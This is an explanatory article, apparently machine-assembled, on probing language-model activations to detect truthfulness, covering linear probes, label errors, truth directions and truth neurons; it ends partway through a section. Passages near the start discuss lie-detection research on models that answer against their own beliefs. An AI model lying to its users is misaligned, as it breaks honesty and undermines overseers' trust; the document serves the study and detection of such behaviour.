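# Detecting truthfulness from language model activations, and what label errors do to the detectors

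## What a truthfulness probe is and where its labels come from

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. For example, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) lists "The city of Surat is located in India" as a true statement in a dataset about cities. A researcher feeds this sentence to the model, without asking it a question, and copies out one vector (a long list of numbers) from partway through the network, at the last token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the last one here is the full stop. The classifier turns that vector into a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researcher reads anything above 0.5 as "true".

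The classifier learned to do this from other sentences, each already given a reference label of "true" or "false". A wrong label can make the classifier less accurate, or make a good classifier look bad.

### From a sentence to a vector

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and carries it through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that appears in some of the early experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads read the vectors at the current token and at all earlier ones, so they can carry information about "Surat" forward to the full stop. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each token position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there instead of replacing it, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty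 Observed?* (2026), its value after layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \sum_{c} \Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and each $\Delta h_c$ is what one attention head or feed-forward part added. Layers have no other channel between them. A probe on the residual stream at layer 15 therefore reads the sum of everything the first 15 layers wrote at that position.

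The neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward part. Each one multiplies the incoming vector by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function to produce one number. "Activation" covers any of these internal quantities, from a single neuron's output to the whole residual vector. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), there is some reason to expect a meaningful feature to line up with individual neurons, but no such reason for the coordinates of the residual stream. This is why methods that look for a few important units tend to search the neurons, while methods that fit a direction across a whole vector tend to use the residual stream.

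Most probes read the last token because only that position can draw on the whole statement, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. This choice assumes that the model carries the relevant information through to the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) list this among the field's flawed assumptions in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, and their own probe searches all the tokens of a statement instead.

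### Training a probe and scoring it

The simplest probe is linear. It computes the score $g(h) = \theta \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $\theta$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ so that the scores match the training set's labels as closely as possible, while the language model's weights stay frozen. The researcher then runs the probe on a test set, which shares no statements with the training set, and compares its scores with that set's labels.

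Two common scores for a probe are accuracy, the share of test items on the correct side of the cut-off, and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe gets three of five right, an accuracy of 60%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises accuracy to 80%. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the ranking is almost exactly reversed, so the scores still carry a lot of information.

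Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe could score well merely because it is good at finding patterns in any large set of numbers. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a set of statements about animals and tested them on the remaining 30%. On the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, all four reached an AUROC of 1.0. When the model's weights were replaced with random ones, the same four probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned, but it may not have been truth. Probing is a correlational method, as the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, and a probe can succeed by reading some other property that goes along with truth in the dataset.

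### Four things a detector might track

Papers on truthfulness detection have at least four different targets, and a reference label does not serve them equally well.

One sense of "truth" is whether the claim itself is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use only this sense, the factual truth or falsehood of a declarative statement. They exclude "What country is Paris in? France", which gives a correct answer but is not a declarative statement.

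Another target is whether the model represents the claim as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". We can label this claim false by checking a map, but that doesn't tell us what a particular model learned during training.

Hallucination detection means predicting whether a model's own answer is correct. The choice of token matters a good deal. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that detection works best at the exact answer tokens, which are those that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model may encode the right answer while generating a wrong one, so the correctness of an answer may not match what the model represents.

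*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make the receiver accept it. A model's belief here is the answer it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie slightly differently, as a false statement that the model believes to be false. In its example, developers have fine-tuned a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky isn't green. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat the words as a reflex.

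Suppose a user asks where Surat is, and that any mismatch between the model's belief and its answer is an attempt to mislead.

| The model believes | The model answers | Reference label for the answer | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | India | true | no |
| Pakistan | Pakistan | false | no |
| India | Pakistan | false | yes |
| Pakistan | India | true | depends on the definition |

The label column depends only on the answer and the map. A reference label therefore measures whether a claim is true and, when the claim is the model's own answer, whether the model answered correctly. It measures what the model represents only where the model is right about the world, and it does not measure whether the model is lying.

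Researchers who study lies first try to check that the model's belief matches the reference answer. Cooney and colleagues keep only the trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a similar filter, with five sampled answers per question, and then defines a lie relative to the belief that those answers reveal. After such a filter, the reference answer can stand in for the belief. But the filter still depends on the reference answers, and a wrong one would cause it to discard a question that the model answered correctly. This may be why Cooney and colleagues first had an AI model remove incorrect and non-unique answers from their question set.

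If two of these properties agree on every training example, we cannot tell from the labels which one the probe picked up, even if every label is correct. Jayabahu (2026) calls this problem perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

### The classifier of 2023

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced an early and influential detector of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Despite the title, their labels recorded whether statements were true. They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small neural network, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and always tested it on a topic absent from its training data, so that it could not succeed by learning patterns specific to that topic.

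The classifier's average accuracy on the held-out topics was 71% for OPT-6.7b, another Meta model, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. These figures are for the best of five layers, so they slightly overstate its accuracy. Accuracy varied widely by topic. With Llama 2, it was 92% on cities and 69% on elements. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written and three people had fact-checked. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, its best accuracy was 64%, and it accepted about 70% of the statements as true. The AUROC for the same layer was 0.76, so the classifier ranked the statements fairly well but the cut-off was badly placed. When Azaria and Mitchell chose a new cut-off using 30% of the statements, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. They suspected that the labels were also less clear-cut for these statements.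 For example, all three judges had marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

The design has lasted. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) still uses a three-layer network modelled on it, next to a linear probe.

### Where labels come from

Filling in templates is the easiest way to produce labeled statements. Marks and Tegmark took a list of world cities from the GeoNames database and filled in "The city of [city] is in [country]" once with the right country and once with a wrong one. They dropped small cities and cities that share a name, and drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears among the true statements. Otherwise, a probe could have learned that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Azaria and Mitchell made false statements by taking a value from another row of the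 same table, and drew again if the two values were identical. This check would not catch every mislabeled statement. If a table listed two inventions by the same person, swapping them would produce a true sentence with the label "false".

Human-written benchmarks cover messier material. TruthfulQA, for instance, contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Some datasets use people only as labellers. In CommonClaim, people labelled statements that GPT-3 generated.

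Benchmark questions usually come with one or more short stored answers, and a hallucination study needs to label whatever the model wrote. Many studies do this by matching the model's text against the stored answers. A common measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, and studies count an answer as correct if its score passes a threshold. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found thresholds of 0.3 in some papers and 0.5 in others, so the same answer can be labeled correct in one study and a hallucination in another.

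The newer alternative is an AI judge, a second language model that reads the question, the stored answer and the new answer and decides whether the new answer is correct. Valjakka and colleagues compared both methods with human labels on 900 answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the answers reached 0.81. The best result for any AI judge was 0.78, on the answers of one of the three models in the study, and no judge scored above 0.71 on the answers of Mistral-7B. ROUGE-L scored between 0.35 and 0.47. A good judge therefore agrees with human labels much more than string matching does, but its agreement depends heavily on the prompt. The judge that scored 0.78 fell to 0.31 on the same answers when it was instructed to check whether the stored answer supported everything in the response.

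### Four ways a label can be wrong

A *random* label error occurs with a probability that may depend on whether the item is really true or false, but on nothing else about it. If $y$ is the correct label, $\tilde{y}$ the recorded one and $x$ the statement, then $P(\tilde{y} \neq y \mid x, y)$ has one value for all true items and one for all false items. An annotator who occasionally presses the wrong key makes errors like this. Azaria and Mitchell created an extreme case by shuffling all their labels. Their classifier then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not simply memorise any labels it was given.

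With a *patterned* error, the chance that a label is wrong depends on $x$. For example, the judge with the strict instructions tended to mark correct answers as hallucinations when they added true details that the short stored answer lacked. Its mistakes were concentrated in longer, more informative answers, and a probe can learn this kind of pattern.

An *outdated* label was right when somebody wrote it and is wrong now. "Pluto is a planet" was correctly labeled "true" until astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. Facts about companies can also go out of date, and those in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset come from a 2022 Forbes list.

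A label is *contested* if informed people disagree about it, or if it marks a claim as true or false when the claim is neither. For example, CommonClaim labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, which a botanist might accept but a cook might not. Marks and Tegmark kept only statements on which the labellers agreed, and this one was still included, so agreement among a few labellers does not rule out a contested label.

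Any of these faults can occur in the training set or the test set. A wrong training label can change $\theta$, and with it every prediction the probe makes. A wrong test label changes only the probe's score, so a perfect probe would get 90% accuracy on a test set with 10% wrong labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) includes a real example of the effect of test labels alone, because the detector has no training labels. It uses perplexity, which is higher when the probability the model assigned to its answer is lower. On one set of search-engine questions, the same detector scoring the same answers had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from an AI judge.

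Label errors often affect both the training and the evaluation of a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses the same stored labels to train its probes and report their results, and these labels mark some correct answers as incorrect. If such errors follow a pattern, a probe can raise its score by learning to reproduce them.

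## Fitting a truth direction with a linear probe

A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $g(h) = \theta \cdot h + b$, which depends only on how far $h$ lies along the direction of $\theta$. If true statements on many topics lie further along that direction than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction. To find one, they need labelled statements, a token and layer at which to read the activations, and a formula for $\theta$. The common formulas can give very different directions for the same statements.

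### Statements, token, layer and test

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used statements on six topics: cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animals, inventors and miscellaneous science. Every statement also had a negated version. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, so the same sentence with "does not mean" is true. The number of statements per topic ranged from 164 to 1,496, so Bürger et al. drew an equal number from each to stop the largest topic from dominating the fit.

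Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to find which token to read. They took two prompts that differ in one word, "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada", each followed by "This statement is:". They ran the model on the true version and stored its residual stream. Then they ran it on the false version, replacing one vector at a time with the stored vector from the same position. If a replacement pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", that vector held information the model uses to choose its answer. In LLaMA-2-13B, the vectors over the statement's last word and its full stop had this effect. Marks and Tegmark read the full stop, because vectors over the last word sometimes cluster by word, so that statements ending in "China" group together whether they are true or not.

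There are several ways to choose the layer. Marks and Tegmark took the deepest layer at which replacing the full stop's vector still had this effect, which was layer 15 in the 13B model. Bürger and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute. At each layer they divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them, and the ratio peaked at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Bao and colleagues applied the same measure to Llama-2-7B and found a clear peak only for the Spanish words, so this method can fail on weaker models. A third option is to train a probe at every layer and compare the probes by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding out part of the training data for testing. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the best layer lay between 12 and 18, depending on the model and dataset. Using the middle layer instead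 lowered AUROC by only about 0.01.

The next steps are to collect the activations, usually subtract their mean, fit $\theta$ and set a threshold. The simplest threshold is the midpoint between the average scores of true and false statements, but it may not suit a new topic, even if the direction does. In their first tests, Bürger and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting each test topic's own mean and setting the threshold at zero. This uses no test labels, but it requires a batch of statements from the new topic, roughly half of them true.

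Finally, the researcher tests the probe on an unseen topic, as Azaria and Mitchell did. Bürger and colleagues trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. They also found that after they removed their two truth-related directions from the training activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. The model therefore has features that correlate with truth for cities in particular, and a probe tested only on more cities could score well by using them.

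### Three formulas

Let $\mu^+$ be the mean activation of the statements labelled true and $\mu^-$ the mean of those labelled false. The difference-in-means probe uses

$$\theta_{\text{DM}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{DM}} \cdot (\mu^+ + \mu^-).$$

The direction from one class mean to the other separates the two means the most when we project the activations onto it. This direction does not depend on how widely the activations in each class spread around their mean.

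Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, corrects for the spread. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together after we subtract each statement's class mean. Then

$$\theta_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

This direction maximises the ratio of the squared distance between the projected class means to the projected variance within the classes, $(\theta \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-))^2 / (\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta)$. It therefore gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

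Logistic regression has no closed formula. It converts each score into a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and searches for the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log \sigma(g(h_i)) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(g(h_i))\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true label and 0 for a false one. The sum penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The last term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength $\lambda$.

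Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression and LDA find the same direction if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. With a very strong regularisation penalty, logistic regression finds the difference-in-means direction, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, because the penalty keeps $\theta$ close to zero, where the loss falls fastest along that direction. With no penalty and perfectly separable classes, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the widest gap between the classes.

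A later section works out how wrong labels affect each formula.

### Four statements by hand

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Two true statements have activations $(3, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, and two false ones have $(1, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$.

The true mean is $(1, 0)$ and the false mean is $(-1, 0)$, so $\theta_{\text{DM}} = (2, 0)$. The midpoint is the origin, which makes $b = 0$.

For LDA, we subtract the class means. The true statements lie at $\pm(2, 2)$ from theirs and the false ones at $\pm(2, 1)$. Averaging the squares and products of these coordinates over the four statements gives

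$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -3 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ -6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the direction $(1, -1)$, with the boundary at $h_1 - h_2 = 0.5$.

| Activation | Label | Difference in means: $2h_1$ | LDA: $5h_1 - 6h_2$ | Logistic limit: $h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$ |
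|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 2)$ | true | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| $(-1, -2)$ | true | −2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| $(1, 1)$ | false | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| $(-3, -1)$ | false | −6 | −9 | −2.5 |

With a cut-off of zero, the difference in means gets two of the four right, while LDA and logistic regression get all four. The two coordinates tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to truth, and LDA and logistic regression use the second coordinate to cancel this shared variation.

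But the difference in means may still be the better estimate of how the model represents truth. Suppose the model stores truth along the first coordinate, and some unrelated feature moves both coordinates at once. Averaging cancels the unrelated feature and recovers $(1, 0)$. The other two directions tilt away from it because that improves classification. Marks and Tegmark make this argument for the difference in means, which they call the mass-mean probe. They apply the covariance correction only when the test and training statements come from the same dataset, since the unrelated variation may differ in other datasets.

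In real models, the methods can find very different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted all three to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow its developer's instruction or a conflicting one from the user, rather than to predict truth. The best accuracies were 81% for the difference in means, 97% for LDA and 92% for logistic regression. Yet the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.02 between the difference in means and LDA, and 0.07 between the difference in means and logistic regression. We should therefore be careful about speaking of "the" truth direction in a model without naming the method.

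The difference in means may also be more stable than logistic weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions fitted on separate halves of the same data. On last-token activations for English text, agreement between the two directions was 0.86 for the difference in means and 0.52 for logistic weights in one model, and 0.88 and 0.68 in another. A different layer or penalty might improve the logistic figures.

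### Moving the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark introduced the difference-in-means probe for truth as part of a larger experiment on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built datasets of statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, including negated and compound versions of some, then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were over 95% accurate on the Spanish words, regardless of the probing method. The difference-in-means probe did worse than logistic regression on the 7B model but about as well on the larger ones.

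These probes were not merely measuring the probability of text, although true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training other probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Those probes did well on the Spanish words, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false.

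A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations. They gave the model two statements about Spanish words, each marked TRUE or FALSE, then a new one followed by "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the residual stream around the end of the new statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

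They measured how much the shift changed the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose this difference is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises it to 0.42 for the false ones. That is an increase of 1.02 out of a gap of 1.2, so the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones, or true ones like false ones if the shift is in the other direction.

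| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
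| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Moving activations along a direction fitted to sentences about cities can change whether the model labels statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone that the model uses information along that direction.

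The direction from likely and unlikely text also had large effects, although it detects truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability are strongly correlated for the Spanish words. If so, some of the other effects might also come from probability.

The scaling also favours the difference in means. In the four-statement example, the difference-in-means shift is $(2, 0)$, with length 2. The LDA shift that changes the LDA score by the required amount is $(0.82, -0.98)$, with length 1.28. The rule projects the difference in means onto the probe's direction, so the shift can never be longer than the difference in means. If logistic regression finds a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the difference in means, its shift is 0.3 times as long. Part of the gap in the table may therefore reflect the length of the shift and not only its direction.

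### A direction that flips with negation

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions instead of one. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate each activation as

$$h \approx \mu_{\text{topic}} + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

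where $\mu_{\text{topic}}$ is the mean for that topic and polarity. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements. For negated ones, it points the other way. Ordinary least squares finds the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that make the squared error of this approximation as small as possible.

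With balanced data, we can get the same answer from differences in means. The true and false means differ by $\delta_A = 2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and by $\delta_N = 2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. Adding and subtracting gives

$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{4}(\delta_A + \delta_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{4}(\delta_A - \delta_N).$$

We can also see why a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones. Its direction is $t_G + t_P$, while true and false negated statements differ along $t_G - t_P$. The dot product of these directions is $\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$. If both vectors have the same length, the probe can't separate the means of true and false negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones on average. This fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B, where statements about cities and their negations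 separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and finally in the same direction.

Bürger and colleagues tested each direction on held-out topics in LLaMA3-8B. The general direction was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate for affirmative statements, but its accuracy was close to 0% for negated ones, as we would expect from a direction that reverses under negation. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal another major direction.

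Their full detector, TTPD, uses $t_G$ together with a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It projects an activation onto both directions and multiplies the projection onto $t_G$, the truth score, by the square root of the number of tokens, because truth scores shrink as statements get longer. A small logistic regression on these two numbers then classifies the statement as true or false. The threshold can therefore vary with polarity, and the detector doesn't need the new topic's mean.

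On unseen topics, TTPD was no better than ordinary logistic regression trained on the same affirmative and negated statements (93.9% and 94.5%). It did better on less familiar material, scoring 75% against 70% on compound statements and 95% against 79% on lies that the model itself told in role-play. Bürger and colleagues give 94% for such lies in the final version of the paper. The role-play test is small, with 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths, and one author sorted them by hand.

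The general direction $t_G$ also works on gemma-2-9b, where *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 with activations recorded under instructions to deceive. The paper favours $t_G$ over a logistic probe because $t_G$ does not depend on a choice of regularisation. But a single direction may be less adequate where the model knows less. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that, in small models, the gap between a full linear probe and a single truth axis widens as the share of facts the model cannot produce increases.

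### How much of the signal is a mean shift?

Lee and colleagues measured how well a difference in means detects hallucinations. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets (TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues) and averaged the AUROC over the nine combinations.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference in means | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
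| Logistic regression, no regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong L2 regularisation | 0.952 |
| Any linear detector after removing the difference in means | about 0.50 |

The result in the last row is largely a mathematical necessity. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant. Projecting out the difference in means makes the class means equal. In the four-statement example, this leaves only the second coordinate, which is 2 and −2 for the true statements and 1 and −1 for the false ones. The AUROC is then exactly 0.5, although the nonlinear rule "true if the coordinate is more than 1.5 away from zero" classifies all four correctly. So removing the difference in means would bring linear detection to chance even if that difference were a poor detector on its own.

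In the other rows, a single direction that accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the activations gets 78% of the way from chance to the score of unregularised logistic regression. The remaining gap, from 0.834 to 0.952, is large enough to matter in practice.

LDA with shrinkage closes 73% of the gap between those two scores. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand statements. Shrinkage blends the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity, which makes the inverse more stable and moves the direction part of the way back towards the plain difference in means. This result suggests that most of the missing signal lies in how the coordinates vary together, as in the worked example, and that the difficulty is estimating this covariance without fitting noise. Strong L2 regularisation addresses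 the same problem.

More complicated detectors did not help. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a neural network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of regularised logistic regression in all nine cases, and the other designs they tried did worse. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that two linear methods, logistic regression and the support vector machine, were more accurate than a neural network, and that the difference in means gave reasonable results.

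These results come from a paired-example design, in which the model reads prepared factual and hallucinated answers instead of writing its own. This design removes differences that arise during generation and makes the geometry easier to measure, but the prepared answers could differ in style as well as in truth. Lee and colleagues found that answer length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out other confounds without testing free-form answers.

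They did run a small pilot of that kind, with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to TruthfulQA questions. The AUROC was 0.943 on the paired examples, but only 0.477, no better than guessing, when they applied the difference in means from those examples to the model's answers. A difference in means computed from the model's answers was almost perpendicular to the one from the paired examples. The mean shifts for the three datasets were also nearly perpendicular to each other, one of several failures of transfer covered later. The figure of 0.952 therefore describes detection within one dataset of prepared answers, and we can't expect the same probe to do as well on a model's own output.

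### Why a truth direction might form

Language models learn to predict the next token from text that isn't labelled as true or false, so it isn't obvious why they should represent truth along a line. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that representing truth this way helps with prediction. False statements tend to appear near other false statements. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents the claim as false can assign a higher probability to other false claims on the page, such as that the Earth is flat.

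Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial dataset to test this idea. Each example has four tokens: two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random. The first pair therefore indicates whether the second is reliable, and the style of the text provides no clue.

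Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes and can distinguish reliable examples from corrupted ones. When it predicts the last token, its loss is 0 on a reliable example, because it can predict the correct attribute with certainty, and $\log |A|$ on a corrupted one, because all $|A|$ attributes are equally likely. Its average loss is therefore $(1-\rho)\log|A|$.

A model that ignores the first pair has to use one compromise for both cases. It gives the correct attribute a probability of $\rho + (1-\rho)/|A|$ and each of the others $(1-\rho)/|A|$. Its average loss is higher, and as the number of attributes grows, the difference approaches

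$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

Keeping track of truth reduces a language model's prediction loss by an amount equal to the uncertainty about whether the example is reliable. The reduction is one bit per prediction if half the examples are corrupted and about 0.08 bits if 1% are, so even a small amount of false text makes truth useful to track.

Ravfogel and colleagues also show how a one-layer transformer can do this. Attention adds together what the model has stored about the first subject and about the attribute next to it. Much of this sum cancels out when the two match, so the vector is shorter than when they don't. Layer normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length. This enlarges the rest of the vector, including the memorised answer for the second subject, more in true examples than in false ones, which makes the prediction more confident when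 the context is true. The rescaling also makes true and false examples linearly separable, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without it the one-layer model has no linear separator at the first attribute.

A version of the model trained with 1% of examples corrupted memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. A linear probe could detect truth only after about 7,500 batches, around when the model also became less confident in the correct attribute after a false first pair. Small transformers trained on pairs of English factual statements went through the same two phases.

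The evidence from ordinary models and text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label normally means that the article presents an event as not having happened, and a statement such as "the talks did not take place" can be true. A more direct test gave LLaMA3-8B statements about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements tended to raise this probability, even after false sentences. LLaMA3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't establish that its truth direction formed in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as probably one of several.

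In the artificial data, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training text. If a misconception appeared in that text more consistently than the correct fact, the same mechanism would place the misconception on the true side.

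## Selecting neurons by how often they matter for true answers

A linear probe gives some weight to every coordinate of a vector, so we can't use it to find out whether a model relies mostly on a few of its parts to choose true answers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, searched for individual neurons that help a model choose true answers. They scored each neuron on each question and kept the neurons that mattered on a large enough share of the questions. They set these neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model did.

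### From single facts to truth in general

This frequency-based selection started with the narrower goal of finding neurons that express single facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for such neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. They used about nine prompts per fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed on most of the fact's prompts, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it until facts had between two and five neurons on average. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by raw activation.

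The prompts for each fact word it differently. Counting how often a neuron matters across them therefore filters out neurons that respond only to one particular phrase. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, had almost no selected neurons in common.

Li and colleagues instead counted how many different questions each neuron mattered for. Questions on unrelated subjects have no fact in common, so a neuron that matters for many of them should be doing something more general, perhaps separating true answers from false ones. But the questions also share a format, and this count cannot exclude neurons that process the format.

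A similar dispute already existed about single facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the same editing methods can also change certain linguistic phenomena, and argues that the patterns stored in feed-forward weights do not amount to knowledge.

### Scoring one neuron on one question

Li and colleagues used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They labelled the answers A and B in random order and told the model to reply with only the letter. They avoided the benchmark's original multiple-choice answers because a simple decision tree can reach 79.6% accuracy on those without being given the question.

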